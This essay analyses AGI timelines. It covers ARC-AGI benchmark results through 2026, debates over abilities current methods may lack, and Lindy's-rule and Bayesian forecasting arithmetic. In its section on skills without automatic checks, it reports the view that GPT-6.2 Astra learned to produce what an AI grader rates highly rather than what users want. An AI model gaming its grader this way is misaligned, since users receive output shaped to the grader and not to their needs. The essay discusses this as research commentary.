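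Language models did badly on these puzzles for years. Afifi-Sabet recounts in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* that on a 2024 podcast, Chollet called language models a dead end for AGI. He also said OpenAI had set the field back five to ten years by drawing money away from other ideas.

The second version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, has harder rules that a solver must often combine or apply in sequence. Chollet and colleagues reported in May 2025 that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on it. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% at 50 cents a puzzle, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four much smaller efforts also passed 85% in that year's competition, using open-source systems that can run offline. The winning score was 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier.

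In March 2026, ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grid puzzles of earlier versions with unfamiliar games. People solved every game, but every leading model scored below 1%. ARC Prize (2026), the organization that runs the tests, described the gap as the difference between following instructions and being able to "genuinely explore, learn, and adapt."

The early failures looked like evidence of a missing ability. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes ARC Prize's review of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In one game, Opus identified that one action rotated a container and another poured paint, but never combined them to copy the target picture. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about key combinations for the arcade game Breakout and wasted its moves. The models identified what individual actions did but did not form a working picture of the game.

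Scores then rose quickly:

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard setup | Setup that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.43% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

OpenAI measured the 38.3% itself, and the other scores come from ARC Prize. To read them, it helps to know the formula, which The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains. For each level, the score is:

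(human actions / AI actions)²

The human figure is the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players, and the score can't exceed 100%. A model that needs five times as many actions as that player gets 4% for the level, while one that needs 1.2 times as many gets 69%. The organizers planned to stop a model at five times the human number of actions. A total below 1% therefore means that the early models failed to complete most levels, so the rise to 70% reflects newly completed levels and not only greater efficiency.

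### What the ARC-AGI results refute

Results on ARC-AGI-3 show that language models can do more than repeat or lightly rearrange what they have read. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track its position and plan moves, which the models in the spring had failed to do.

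When models still scored below 1%, Chollet said that any rapid improvement would be real progress toward AGI, as Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported. In September he said that progress had been twice as fast as he predicted, and moved his forecast for AGI earlier, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). A narrow version of his 2024 view could still be right. Most language models at the time had little training by reinforcement learning and did not reason at length before answering, so pretraining alone may have been a dead end. But developers made further progress by extending current methods, as people who believe in scaling expected.

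For nearly a decade, Marcus had argued that AI needs symbolic world models, which represent a situation with explicit objects and rules. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product now builds them. Marcus may have been right that AI lacked this ability, but if ordinary training was enough to produce it, he may have overestimated how hard it would be to get. This is hard to confirm because OpenAI has published little about how Astra works. For Marcus, the key question is how robust the new ability is.

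There are reasons to doubt that the ability behind Opus 5's ARC-AGI-3 result is completely general. Opus 5 was the first Claude model that Anthropic developed after the benchmark's format became public, so the company could have trained it on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares this result with the model's performance on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, where it improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. In a Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same type, although Witness can't show what data Anthropic used.

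A high score can also come from a system with no general ability. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a tiny transformer, with 75 million parameters, trained on ARC puzzles alone. After about four hours of training on one chip, it solved 76% of a public set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, but only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. Astra's results deserve more weight because the same model also writes software and proves theorems.

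ARC Prize warns against treating a perfect score on the interactive reasoning benchmark as proof of AGI because the benchmark's games are closed and deterministic (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). In these games, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, whereas most jobs are neither closed nor deterministic.

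### Learning from little experience

People need far fewer examples than machines to learn many skills. Training changes a network's weights slightly after each batch of examples, and a reliable skill usually takes an enormous number of them. Transformer compares a Florida teenager, who needs 50 hours of supervised driving to qualify for a license, with Waymo's self-driving system, which has driven more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so Waymo's system has had over 130,000 times as much real practice.

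This comparison exaggerates the gap. Waymo's total includes all the miles its cars have driven, and they may have needed fewer to learn. The teenager also started with 16 years of seeing, moving and riding in cars, and a brain that evolution had shaped for getting around. Pretraining might play a similar role for a language model by letting it learn new tasks from less experience. Astra's efficiency on ARC-AGI-3 supports this idea, since it learned each game in fewer moves than most people. But the score counts only moves in the game, not the thinking between moves or the practice the model had beforehand.

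A small game is quick to learn because all its rules fit on a page of notes. Driving, nursing and managing a team depend on thousands of small judgments that are hard to write down. No ARC-AGI test shows that a model can learn such a skill from a few weeks of practice.

An AI system may not need to learn as efficiently as a person. A company can train a model once and run as many copies as it can afford, which spreads the cost of inefficient learning across all of them. Waymo's cars, for example, share what the system learns, whereas each new human driver has to learn from scratch. Inefficient learning would therefore be an obstacle to AGI only in work where experience is scarce for everyone or conditions change too quickly for past data to be useful. It is unclear how much of the economy consists of such work, and no standard test measures it.

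### Learning on the job

Developers normally freeze a model's weights when training ends. During a task, the model can still use the text in its context, but the context has limited room and the model loses it when the task ends. Unlike a new employee, who should get better at the job within days of making a mistake, a model with frozen weights will improve only if someone has kept a record of the mistake and the model uses it well.

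Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, considers it a basic flaw that language models imitate people instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions, as animals do throughout their lives. He made this argument in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Supporters of scaling often quote Sutton's "bitter lesson," which is that general methods using lots of computing power usually beat attempts to build in human knowledge, but he doesn't think language models are the best example of such a method.

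Results on ARC-AGI-3 provide clear evidence of how much retained experience matters. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% when the test software discarded its reasoning after every action, and 38.3%, with the same weights, when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older material. Chollet accepted settings like these as fair, provided that all customers can use them and nobody developed them for the test. The results suggest that software that manages a model's memory can supply some of what looked like a missing ability, at least within a single game.

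Results on longer tasks are more mixed. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* describes a 141-hour run of Minecraft, an open-ended game about exploring and building. Astra got further than any earlier AI and kept useful notes, including a reminder that a tall green thing was sugarcane, not a dangerous creature. Then an explosion destroyed the chest holding its best equipment and the bed that marked its return point, and it spent the next several hours doing little besides growing potatoes. One run of one game is limited evidence, but the model failed to make a new plan after a serious setback, even though it had successfully recorded small lessons.

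Ord thinks that a lack of experience could hold back even a very intelligent system. In a July 2026 interview, he compared such a system to a brilliant 21-year-old graduate, who could get an entry-level job anywhere but wouldn't be ready to run Apple, having not lived through the mistakes, conflicts and business cycles that senior people have. He guessed that catching up could take from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. He also listed things that might shorten the delay, such as pooling experience across copies, better simulations and new workplace data.

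Developers can also retrain a model on records of its earlier copies' work, and they already release new versions every few months. A company with enough usable records could therefore improve its models regularly without changing their design. The case for a missing ability would be stronger if models worked at the same company for months, with saved notes and regular updates, and still didn't improve as employees do. Benchmarks that last minutes, hours or days are too short to show this.

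### Success without an automatic check

Reinforcement learning has worked best with verifiable rewards, which let a model learn easily from many attempts. By contrast, Ord suggests that an AI system learning to run a profitable café this way might first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. He says there is little theory of how systems would become superhuman at skills that are harder to check.

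AI researcher Nathan Lambert takes a similar view of the near future in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026). He predicts that models will be superhuman engineers of large computing systems within a few years, because speed and cost are easy to measure. He expects this to make experiments much easier without making models "dramatically different in nature." He leaves open whether models will become superhuman in economically valuable ways outside mathematics and coding. Marcus also suspects that Astra will be best in fields with verifiable answers.

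Test results offer some support. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert mathematics problems, and 100% on a test of exploiting software flaws. But it scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench, a set of business tasks that involve several steps and applications. It also fell in the rankings on a test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations and did worse than its predecessor at customer support.

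The pattern has exceptions. Astra scored only 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests software engineering and system administration, where checking is relatively easy. It also did worse than its predecessor at scientific programming. Percentages from different tests are weak evidence of which field is harder, because each test's designers choose its difficulty. Some work outside mathematics and coding is also improving steadily. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Astra scored 72.6%, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and took 40 minutes per task instead of 75, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

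Writing may be the clearest example of a skill without a good check. Mowshowitz reports that Every, a company whose 30-person team tries new models on its own work, called GPT-6.2 Astra "a real step back for writing." Nobody describes the model's mathematics that way. In *AI #196*, another November 2026 post, Mowshowitz calls AI systems "remarkably bad" at writing in general. These are opinions, and one user Mowshowitz quotes thinks Astra writes more clearly than the leading Claude models.

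Developers can use human ratings, or another AI model as a grader, when no automatic check exists, but the model may then learn to please the grader. Mowshowitz writes that Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. Better training tasks could also help. Companies sell developers practice environments for reinforcement learning, and Lambert describes their average quality as remarkably low and clearly fixable. Leading companies still benefit from buying them. If poor environments already produce gains, some of today's weakness outside mathematics and code may be due to carelessly made environments rather than a limit of reinforcement learning.

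This disagreement is hard to settle because good benchmarks and good training rewards both need a reliable way to tell better answers from worse ones. When an automatic check exists, developers can train against it, and models tend to gain the ability they supposedly lacked. Without one, developers can't easily train the skill, and researchers can't easily measure whether models have it.

### New concepts and good questions

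People long cited mathematics as something that language models would not do creatively. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof about the Navier–Stokes equations had come two months earlier. Before either proof, AI had disproved a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. Ord called this result impressive because it connected two areas of mathematics that nobody had known were related.

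These results refute the claim that current methods can't produce anything new. A proof that the best mathematicians failed to find for more than 150 years was not in the training data, and the combination of ideas that led to it is new even if some of the ideas were not. Even if the machine found the proof by recombining existing knowledge, a great deal of human mathematics could be described the same way.

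The results are weaker evidence about abilities outside mathematics, because few tasks in law, management or politics have a measure of success that a computer can check. A computer can check whether a proof is valid, so a system can try an enormous number of approaches and discard the failures. Even shortening a proof has a clear target, since a computer can count the lines and confirm that the shorter proof is still valid.

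People also chose the problems. Ord points out that there are infinitely many mathematical statements and that most are of no interest. Someone has to pick the ones worth proving, and sometimes invent the concepts needed to state them. Before Claude Shannon created information theory, nobody could ask how much information a noisy channel can carry. Ord said in July that AI had not shown this kind of creativity, but he did not claim it never would. One possible reason for the gap is that current training rewards a model for answering the question it receives, while the value of a new question may not be clear for decades.

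The best argument from mathematics against the view that AI can't invent concepts is that hard proofs often require new ones. If mathematicians start using ideas from the Riemann proof to solve other problems, or to ask new ones, that view will be difficult to defend. It is too early to tell whether they will.

AI research depends on choosing good questions, and the evidence on whether current models can do this is mixed. Buntz describes an experiment in which AI agents worked alone as researchers for six days with budgets of $3,000. They competently reviewed the literature, wrote code, ran experiments and produced papers. But they kept pursuing weak hypotheses and had trouble using reviewers' comments, and their papers were rated "reject" and "strong reject." GPT-6.2 Astra, however, set a record on TasteVal, a test of "research taste." Mowshowitz cautions that TasteVal may measure skill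 at designing experiments rather than taste, that another commentator found serious problems with it, and that some answers may have leaked.

A system might qualify as AGI without being able to make conceptual leaps. Few jobs involve anything like inventing a branch of mathematics, so a system could do most economically valuable work without this ability. It matters more to forecasts in which AI finds whatever idea current methods lack. Ord thinks AI's prospects of finding it depend on whether progress in AI research comes mostly from small improvements, which today's models may be able to make, or from rare conceptual leaps. Lambert thinks AI could automate research on the design and data of the current class of models within two or three years, and expects good ideas to become more valuable as engineering gets cheaper.

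### Predicting and planning in the physical world

LeCun argues that language models learn to predict text, which leaves out most of what people know about how objects move, break and block one another. Predicting every pixel of a video has the opposite problem, because most of the detail is irrelevant. He thinks a system needs an abstract model of the world that keeps only the relevant details and lets it simulate actions before choosing one. He expects a system without such a model to plan badly over many steps.

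Newer evidence counts against the broad form of this claim. Astra built models of unfamiliar games and planned with them, although it was not built to LeCun's design. Tom's Hardware reports that it also finished Portal, a puzzle game set in a three-dimensional world with its own physics, in 24 hours. This is weaker evidence than the ARC-AGI-3 scores because instructions for finishing Portal are widely available online, but playing the game still requires a model to connect what it sees with what its actions will do.

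Robots are a better test. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41% on a robotics benchmark called Ember-0, up from the previous record of 20%, and it was also faster. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that general methods with plenty of computing power will win in robotics as well. But Astra still failed more than half the test, and a benchmark covers only a small part of what a plumber or nurse does. Supporters of LeCun's approach can also point to V-JEPA 2, a Meta model of the kind he favors. According to Transformer, a robot using it followed commands to move objects it had never seen before.

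So far, neither language models nor world models have produced a robot that can do most physical jobs. Collecting physical experience is slow and expensive, which would limit both approaches, so it is hard to tell whether current methods lack an ability or only data. Forecasts of AGI have to account for physical work such as plumbing if they cover all economically valuable work, but they can leave it out if they cover only cognitive tasks.

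### Which barriers have fallen

By December 2026, current methods had clearly overcome three predicted barriers. They can infer unfamiliar rules from a few examples, build and use a model of a small new world, and find original proofs of famous conjectures. Their physical skill is improving but remains well short of people's. There is no good test of whether models can learn a job over months, exercise judgment where experts disagree about the right answer, or choose questions that turn out to matter. These might be real barriers, or models might already be better at them than anyone can measure.

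The speed at which models have mastered tested abilities is a poor guide to how long the untested ones will take. Sarma and colleagues note that models often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted about eight months. But researchers choose benchmarks partly because they are easy to score, which also makes them easier to train for. The abilities that remain are mostly the ones that are slow, expensive or impossible to check. Ord adds that nobody knows how many layers of ability are left to master, and there could be one or ten.

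Skeptics can make their claims easier to test by naming tasks in advance. At the end of 2024, Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage made a bet on AI's ability to do ten tasks. In September 2026, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them.

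## Whether a missing idea would mean a long delay

Suppose that current methods do lack something AGI needs, such as the ability to keep learning on the job. People often conclude that AGI must be decades away. Their argument has three premises:

1. Current methods will not reach AGI without another major idea.
2. Researchers will take a long time to find that idea.
3. Once they find it, they will take a long time to develop it and scale it up.

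If current methods are insufficient, either a slow search for the missing ideas or a slow scale-up would be enough to make AGI distant. But people who agree that the methods are insufficient can disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. In 2024, LeCun estimated that it would take roughly a decade or less. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (TsviBT), also argues that important ideas are probably missing, but gives a median of about 2075. His demanding definition of AGI (a system that can reshape the world by working out how to make discoveries, as humanity did) explains only part of the gap.

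### Whether another major idea is necessary

Many researchers accept some version of the first premise. Marcus, in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, answers "Probably so." Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind report a "relatively broad consensus" that today's recipe of pretraining, fine-tuning and longer thinking, with weights frozen afterward, is not enough for human-level AGI.

That consensus is narrower than Marcus's claim. The DeepMind researchers distinguish evolutions of the current approach from paradigm shifts. Evolutions include much longer memory, continual learning and better training for agents, and a large research community is already working on them with frontier-scale models. A paradigm shift would be something like a completely new architecture or a new way of training. They think AGI will require some evolutions but don't say it will require a paradigm shift.

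A person can agree that today's models lack something and still expect ordinary research to supply it within a few years. The case for a long delay is much stronger if finding the missing piece requires a paradigm shift. The barriers that fell in 2026 make the need for such a shift less likely than it seemed two years ago, but several important abilities remain untested.

### Alexander's objection

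In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that even if AGI requires another paradigm shift, that wouldn't make it distant. He asks how far back the field would have to go to find its wrong turn. His landmarks are neural networks in the 1950s, multilayer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and chain-of-thought reasoning in 2024.

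Alexander thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the human brain is a neural network. LeCun accepts deep learning but thinks language models were a mistake, so on his view the missing idea is about as big as the transformer. Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else, so for him the missing idea may be as big as deep learning.

To estimate the wait for an idea of that size, Alexander uses Lindy's rule, which says that something that has lasted for a certain time should be expected to last about as long again. If the last comparable advance came t0 years ago, the chance that the next one arrives within t years is:

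P = t / (t + t0)

| Last comparable advance | Years ago (t0) | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multilayer networks | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

Alexander's main point, drawn from the 25% column, is that someone who thinks AGI needs another idea as big as the transformer or deep learning should give that idea a 25% chance of arriving in the next three to five years. Many believers in scaling expect AGI to take about that long.

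He also responds to two arguments for a longer delay. The first is that ideas may get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. He thinks growth in the number of researchers usually offsets this. The field of AI has added researchers unusually fast, and AI systems will increasingly help with research, so he treats Lindy's rule as an upper bound on the wait. The second argument is that a new idea may take years to scale up. He replies that the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went mostly into building bigger systems, and that companies now have the computing power they lacked then.

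Finally, Alexander argues that companies have little reason to gamble on a new paradigm while scaling still works. If scaling stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try proposals they already have. Then progress would resume at about the same rate. He concludes that extrapolating from current models is the best way to forecast AI, even if those models can't reach AGI themselves.

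This is a good argument against treating a missing idea as proof of a long delay. But the same rule gives a 25% chance that the next idea as important as the transformer will take more than 27 years, so it doesn't justify confidence in a short delay either.

### Where Lindy's rule comes from

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, derive the formula from a simple model. Suppose advances arrive at random at an average rate of λ per year, and nobody knows λ. For a given rate, the chance of no advance in the next t years is e^(−λt). After t0 years without an advance, high rates look unlikely, and the probability density for each rate is t0 × e^(−λt0). Averaging over every possible rate gives:

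P(no advance within t years) = ∫ e^(−λt) × t0 × e^(−λt0) dλ = t0 / (t0 + t)

Subtracting this from 1 gives Lindy's rule, even though the search never gets easier or harder in this model. In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) makes the more general point that the effect appears even when the underlying rate is constant, as long as people are uncertain what it is. He distinguishes an empirical Lindy effect, which appears in measured lifespans, from an epistemic one, which comes from how people model their own ignorance.

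Alexander's argument relies on the epistemic kind, since half a dozen landmarks are too few to establish a statistical pattern. In a companion post, Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, he recommends the rule for cases of true ignorance. Someone who knows nothing about geysers should expect one that erupted ten minutes ago to erupt again long before one that has been quiet for 100,000 years, though a geologist who had studied both could make a better prediction.

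### Objections to the rule

Commenters on Astral Codex Ten complained that the argument rests on a single data point. One also noticed that its forecasts move later the longer no advance comes. The rule now gives even odds of an advance by 2035, but if nothing has matched the transformer by 2033, it will give a median wait of another 16 years. Another commenter defended this with the example of a video game player hunting for an item without knowing how rare it is. The longer the player fails to find it, the rarer it probably is, so the expected wait should grow. Buses, in contrast, follow a timetable, so one becomes more likely to arrive as time passes. AI research would be like waiting for a bus if researchers had a known list of steps to finish, but they have no such list.

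A better objection is that people do know something about how often major advances occur. The gaps between the dated landmarks on Alexander's list are 43, 7, 5 and 2 years, which might suggest that the next advance will come very soon. But human feedback and chain-of-thought reasoning may not be comparable to the transformer, because they improved language models without replacing them.

Sevilla and Erdil have a version of the rule for several past advances. If S advances have occurred since the first one, T years ago, then:

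P(no advance within t years) = (1 + t/T)^(−S)

Counting only the transformer gives the same 25% chance of an advance within three years as before. The chance falls to 14% if we count multilayer networks, deep learning and the transformer, and rises to 50% if we count all four landmarks since 2010. We can't use the history of AI to choose between these figures without first deciding which advances were big enough to count.

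Sevilla and Erdil also warn that their formula is a poor guide when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait. To make the calculation work, they in effect add one imaginary success, which makes very low rates unlikely. A skeptic who thinks the missing idea is far harder to find than the transformer has reason to expect a longer wait than the formula gives. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out that the older rule on which theirs is based typically overestimates the chance of unprecedented events. But the older rule can also underestimate that chance, because it doesn't account for improving technology, which can make an event more likely over time.

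### Measuring the wait in years or in research

Lindy's rule counts every year equally, although far more people work on AI now than in 2017. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) measured the wait for AGI in researcher-years and computing power as well as calendar years. The report's central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, but other plausible assumptions gave 1% to 18%. These figures predate the recent wave of progress and are too old to use as a forecast.

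The unit used to measure the wait for an advance can matter as much as the choice of past advance. Suppose the amount of relevant research has grown by 25% a year since 2017 and keeps growing at that rate. The next three years would contain about 10% more research than the past nine. The chance of another transformer-sized advance within three years rises from 25% to 52% if the wait is measured by the amount of research done instead of by years.

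TsviBT would reject the calculation because the kind of research that matters has grown much less. On this view, major ideas come from a few people thinking deeply about intelligence, while most new researchers scale up, apply or vary existing ideas. Many of them also think alike, so twice as many researchers don't try twice as many different things. And if each insight depends on the one before it, adding people can barely speed up progress.

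### Needing several ideas

Alexander's estimate is for one new idea. TsviBT expects AGI to need several and suggests modeling the wait with a mixture of Erlang distributions. Each Erlang distribution describes the total time for a fixed number of successive random waits, and the mixture accounts for uncertainty about that number.

Lindy's rule extends easily to this case. If ideas arrive one after another at the same unknown rate, the chance of getting n of them within t years is:

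P = (t / (t + t0))^n

With t0 = 9, the chance of getting two ideas within three years is 6%, compared with 25% for one. The median wait rises from 9 years for one idea to about 22 for two and about 48 for four. So someone who accepts Alexander's rule but thinks AGI needs four more ideas as big as the transformer could reach a date close to TsviBT's.

TsviBT expects several missing ideas mainly because people underestimate what an idea has to include. They say that AI just needs memory, or self-play, and then treat the first working example as a solution. In self-play, a system improves by competing against copies of itself, as Google DeepMind's AlphaZero did at board games. TsviBT argues that the self-play in evolution, or among children, is much richer. A lack of visible obstacles doesn't show that researchers know how to build AGI, just as a bridge needs more than a lack of obstacles to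 stay up.

Max H, a commenter on TsviBT's post, replied that there can't be very many independent hard problems, because evolution solved them all without understanding any of them. Language models are some evidence that people can solve at least some of those problems much faster than evolution did. Max H's argument doesn't depend on repeating evolution's search on computers, which TsviBT thinks would itself require new ideas and an enormous amount of time or computing power. The argument is a reason to doubt that very many ideas are missing, though it can't distinguish one missing idea from four.

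TsviBT's 2023 post gave AGI a 3–10% chance of arriving in the next 10 to 15 years, an estimate that also needs to take account of what has happened since. In a later comment, TsviBT said that results counting against this view would include an AI doing insightful science on its own, or an AI producing many mathematical concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians. This year's proofs come closer to such results than anything available in 2023, but it's still unclear whether they contain concepts that mathematicians will use elsewhere.

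### From a new idea to a working system

Alexander's claim that companies have "already scaled up" is persuasive if the new idea runs on the chips they own. A company could then test the idea at small scale and, if it worked, train a very large model without waiting years for a data center. Companies also have engineers who know how to run huge training jobs, as well as customers ready to try the result.

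The missing idea might need different equipment, though. Genewein and colleagues mention analog computing and neuromorphic hardware, which imitates features of the brain, as possible parts of a paradigm shift. Today's data centers might be of little use to a system built on either. The long lead times for chip factories and power plants would then apply again, at least for the parts that existing factories couldn't make.

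People may also take years to recognize a good idea. One Astral Codex Ten commenter recalls leaving an AI PhD program in 2016, six years after the date on Alexander's list, partly because deep learning seemed like a fad. The remaining wait could therefore be shorter than Lindy's rule suggests, if the missing idea already exists in a paper that few people have read, or longer, if an idea discovered tomorrow goes unnoticed until 2032.

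Companies' reluctance to leave a method that works could also prolong the delay. Alexander dates the scaling trend from 2019 and uses Lindy's rule to give it a 22% chance of ending within two years and a median of seven more years. If companies start searching seriously only when scaling fails, much of the wait for a new idea may not have begun. Alexander answers that they could search through existing proposals in months. That is possible, but a proposal that looks good in small experiments may fail in large ones, and each failure at full scale takes time and money.

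Companies might also have less money by then. Sarma and colleagues think another "AI winter," a long period of reduced progress, remains plausible. The possible causes they list include a technical plateau, tighter credit and public backlash. If current methods are insufficient, investors will probably learn this from a plateau, so funding could fall just when researchers need it to develop alternatives. TsviBT considers a severe winter unlikely because language models can already make a lot of money. Existing data centers would also remain after a crash, and researchers might be able to rent them cheaply.

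Alexander's companion post gives the airspeed record as an example of stalled progress. The record rose through three or four generations of engines, each replacing the last as it reached its limits, then stopped at about 3,500 kilometers an hour because nobody had enough reason to pay for something faster. The incentive to build AGI is much stronger, but the example shows that a new paradigm doesn't arrive automatically when an old one reaches its limits.

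### Whether AI could invent its own successor

AI that falls short of AGI could still help find the missing idea. Current systems already do a growing share of AI research. Nick Tarleton, another commenter on TsviBT's post, thought it would be bizarre for the remaining conceptual progress to take decades when AI was superhuman at some mathematics and software and its remaining flaws had attracted enormous attention.

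Sarma and colleagues describe a strong form of insufficiency, in which current systems can't reliably make the conceptual leaps needed for breakthroughs such as a good way to combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning. In that case, people would still have to find the missing idea themselves.

TsviBT compares research to a computer program to explain why even very good AI assistance might not help much. If a program spends half its running time on one step, cutting that step to almost nothing makes the program about twice as fast, but improving the step further does almost nothing. Similarly, if AI sped up coding and experiments without helping people think of really new ideas, research would speed up once and then be limited by the need for those ideas.

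How much this matters depends on how people find new paradigms. Vladimir Nesov, also replying to TsviBT, argued that when researchers have many new parts to combine, they can discover a lot by tinkering, without first understanding why a combination should work. Once they have tried most of the simple combinations, he argued, further progress requires better understanding. AI agents that run thousands of experiments should be very good at tinkering. They would find the missing idea quickly if it is a combination of existing parts, and would otherwise exhaust the simple combinations sooner.

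The evidence doesn't yet show which kind of idea is missing. AI's mathematical discoveries strongly suggest that current systems can contribute something original to a search. But AI has a much weaker record at choosing research questions, and Ord says in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) that AI self-improvement might not work.

Even the strong form of insufficiency doesn't imply a delay of decades. People invented deep learning and the transformer without much help from AI. If AI can't help with the next idea, the search returns to roughly its past pace, which is the one Lindy's rule uses. To argue for a much longer delay, a skeptic also has to show that the next idea is harder to find than the earlier ones, or that AGI needs several new ideas.

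### Combining the possibilities

A simple mixture shows how much a possible missing idea should change a forecast. Suppose there is a 50% chance that current methods are enough and that, if they are, AGI has a 70% chance of arriving within five years. If they aren't enough, suppose AGI needs one transformer-sized idea followed by two years of scaling. The idea then has to arrive within three years, which has a probability of 3/(3 + 9), or 25%. The chance of AGI within five years is:

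0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 25% = 47.5%

Allowing for a missing idea lowers the probability from 70% to 47.5%, a large drop that still leaves AGI within five years close to an even bet. The inputs are illustrative, so it helps to change them one at a time:

| Change to the assumptions | Chance of AGI within five years |
|---|---|
| None | 47.5% |
| Current methods have only a 20% chance of being enough | 34% |
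| If current methods are enough, AGI within five years is 40% likely instead of 70% | 32.5% |
| The missing idea is as big as deep learning | 43% |
| AGI needs two transformer-sized ideas | 38% |
| Scaling up the new idea takes five years | 35% |
| Scaling up the new idea takes no time | 53% |
| A fall in funding halves the speed of the search | 42% |
| AI doubles the speed of the search | 55% |
| The wait depends on research, which grows by 25% a year | 61% |

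If current methods have an even chance of being enough, and a 70% chance of producing AGI within five years if they are, then the chance of AGI within five years is at least 35%, whatever we assume about the missing idea. To get a figure under 10%, a forecaster has to be nearly certain that current methods will fail and also have a reason to expect an unusually slow search or scale-up, such as a need for several ideas or for new hardware. Near-certainty alone isn't enough, because the chance would still be 25% if AGI needed only one transformer-sized idea and two years of scaling.

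The possibility of a missing idea has a larger effect on later dates. Suppose AGI is certain to arrive within 20 years if current methods are enough. If they aren't, there is a one-in-three chance that the idea takes more than 18 years to find, leaving too little time to scale it up before the 20 years are over. The mixture therefore gives about a 17% chance that AGI has not arrived by the end of 2046, even though it gives nearly even odds of AGI within five years.

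## Measurements that would reveal a harder path

A forecaster who sees a 50% chance today that AGI requires a missing idea should revise that estimate after a year of new results. Only diagnostic evidence deserves much weight, meaning results that are clearly more likely if AGI is hard than if it is not, or the reverse. A record benchmark score that both sides expected should barely change the estimate, however impressive it is.

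### How much one result should change a forecast

The likelihood ratio measures how diagnostic a result is. It is the probability of the result if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For the claim that current methods are insufficient, Bayes' rule gives:

new odds = old odds × P(result if insufficient) / P(result if sufficient)

Suppose a forecaster has a 40% credence in insufficiency, or odds of 2 to 3, and then sees a result that is half as likely if insufficiency is true as if it is false. That likelihood ratio of 1/2 lowers the odds to 1 to 3, a credence of 25%. Another result of the same strength would lower it to 14%, but only if it were independent of the first, and two tests of the same model on similar tasks mostly measure the same thing.

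The formula is simple, but people have to estimate both probabilities, and they should do so before they see the result, because afterward it is easy to believe that one's own view had predicted it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from April 2026, is a good example of stating an update in advance. It considers what it would mean if AI help were as valuable to Anthropic as having its technical staff do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The author thought this very unlikely but promised to shorten timelines radically if it turned out to be true.

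A single disappointing model is usually weak evidence that current methods are not enough. Its developer may have wanted a cheaper product, made a mistake in training or saved its chips for something else, and all of these can happen either way. If a disappointing release has a 25% chance when current methods are not enough and a 20% chance when they are, the likelihood ratio is 1.25, and the forecaster's credence that they are not enough rises from 40% to about 45%.

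### The GPT-5 update

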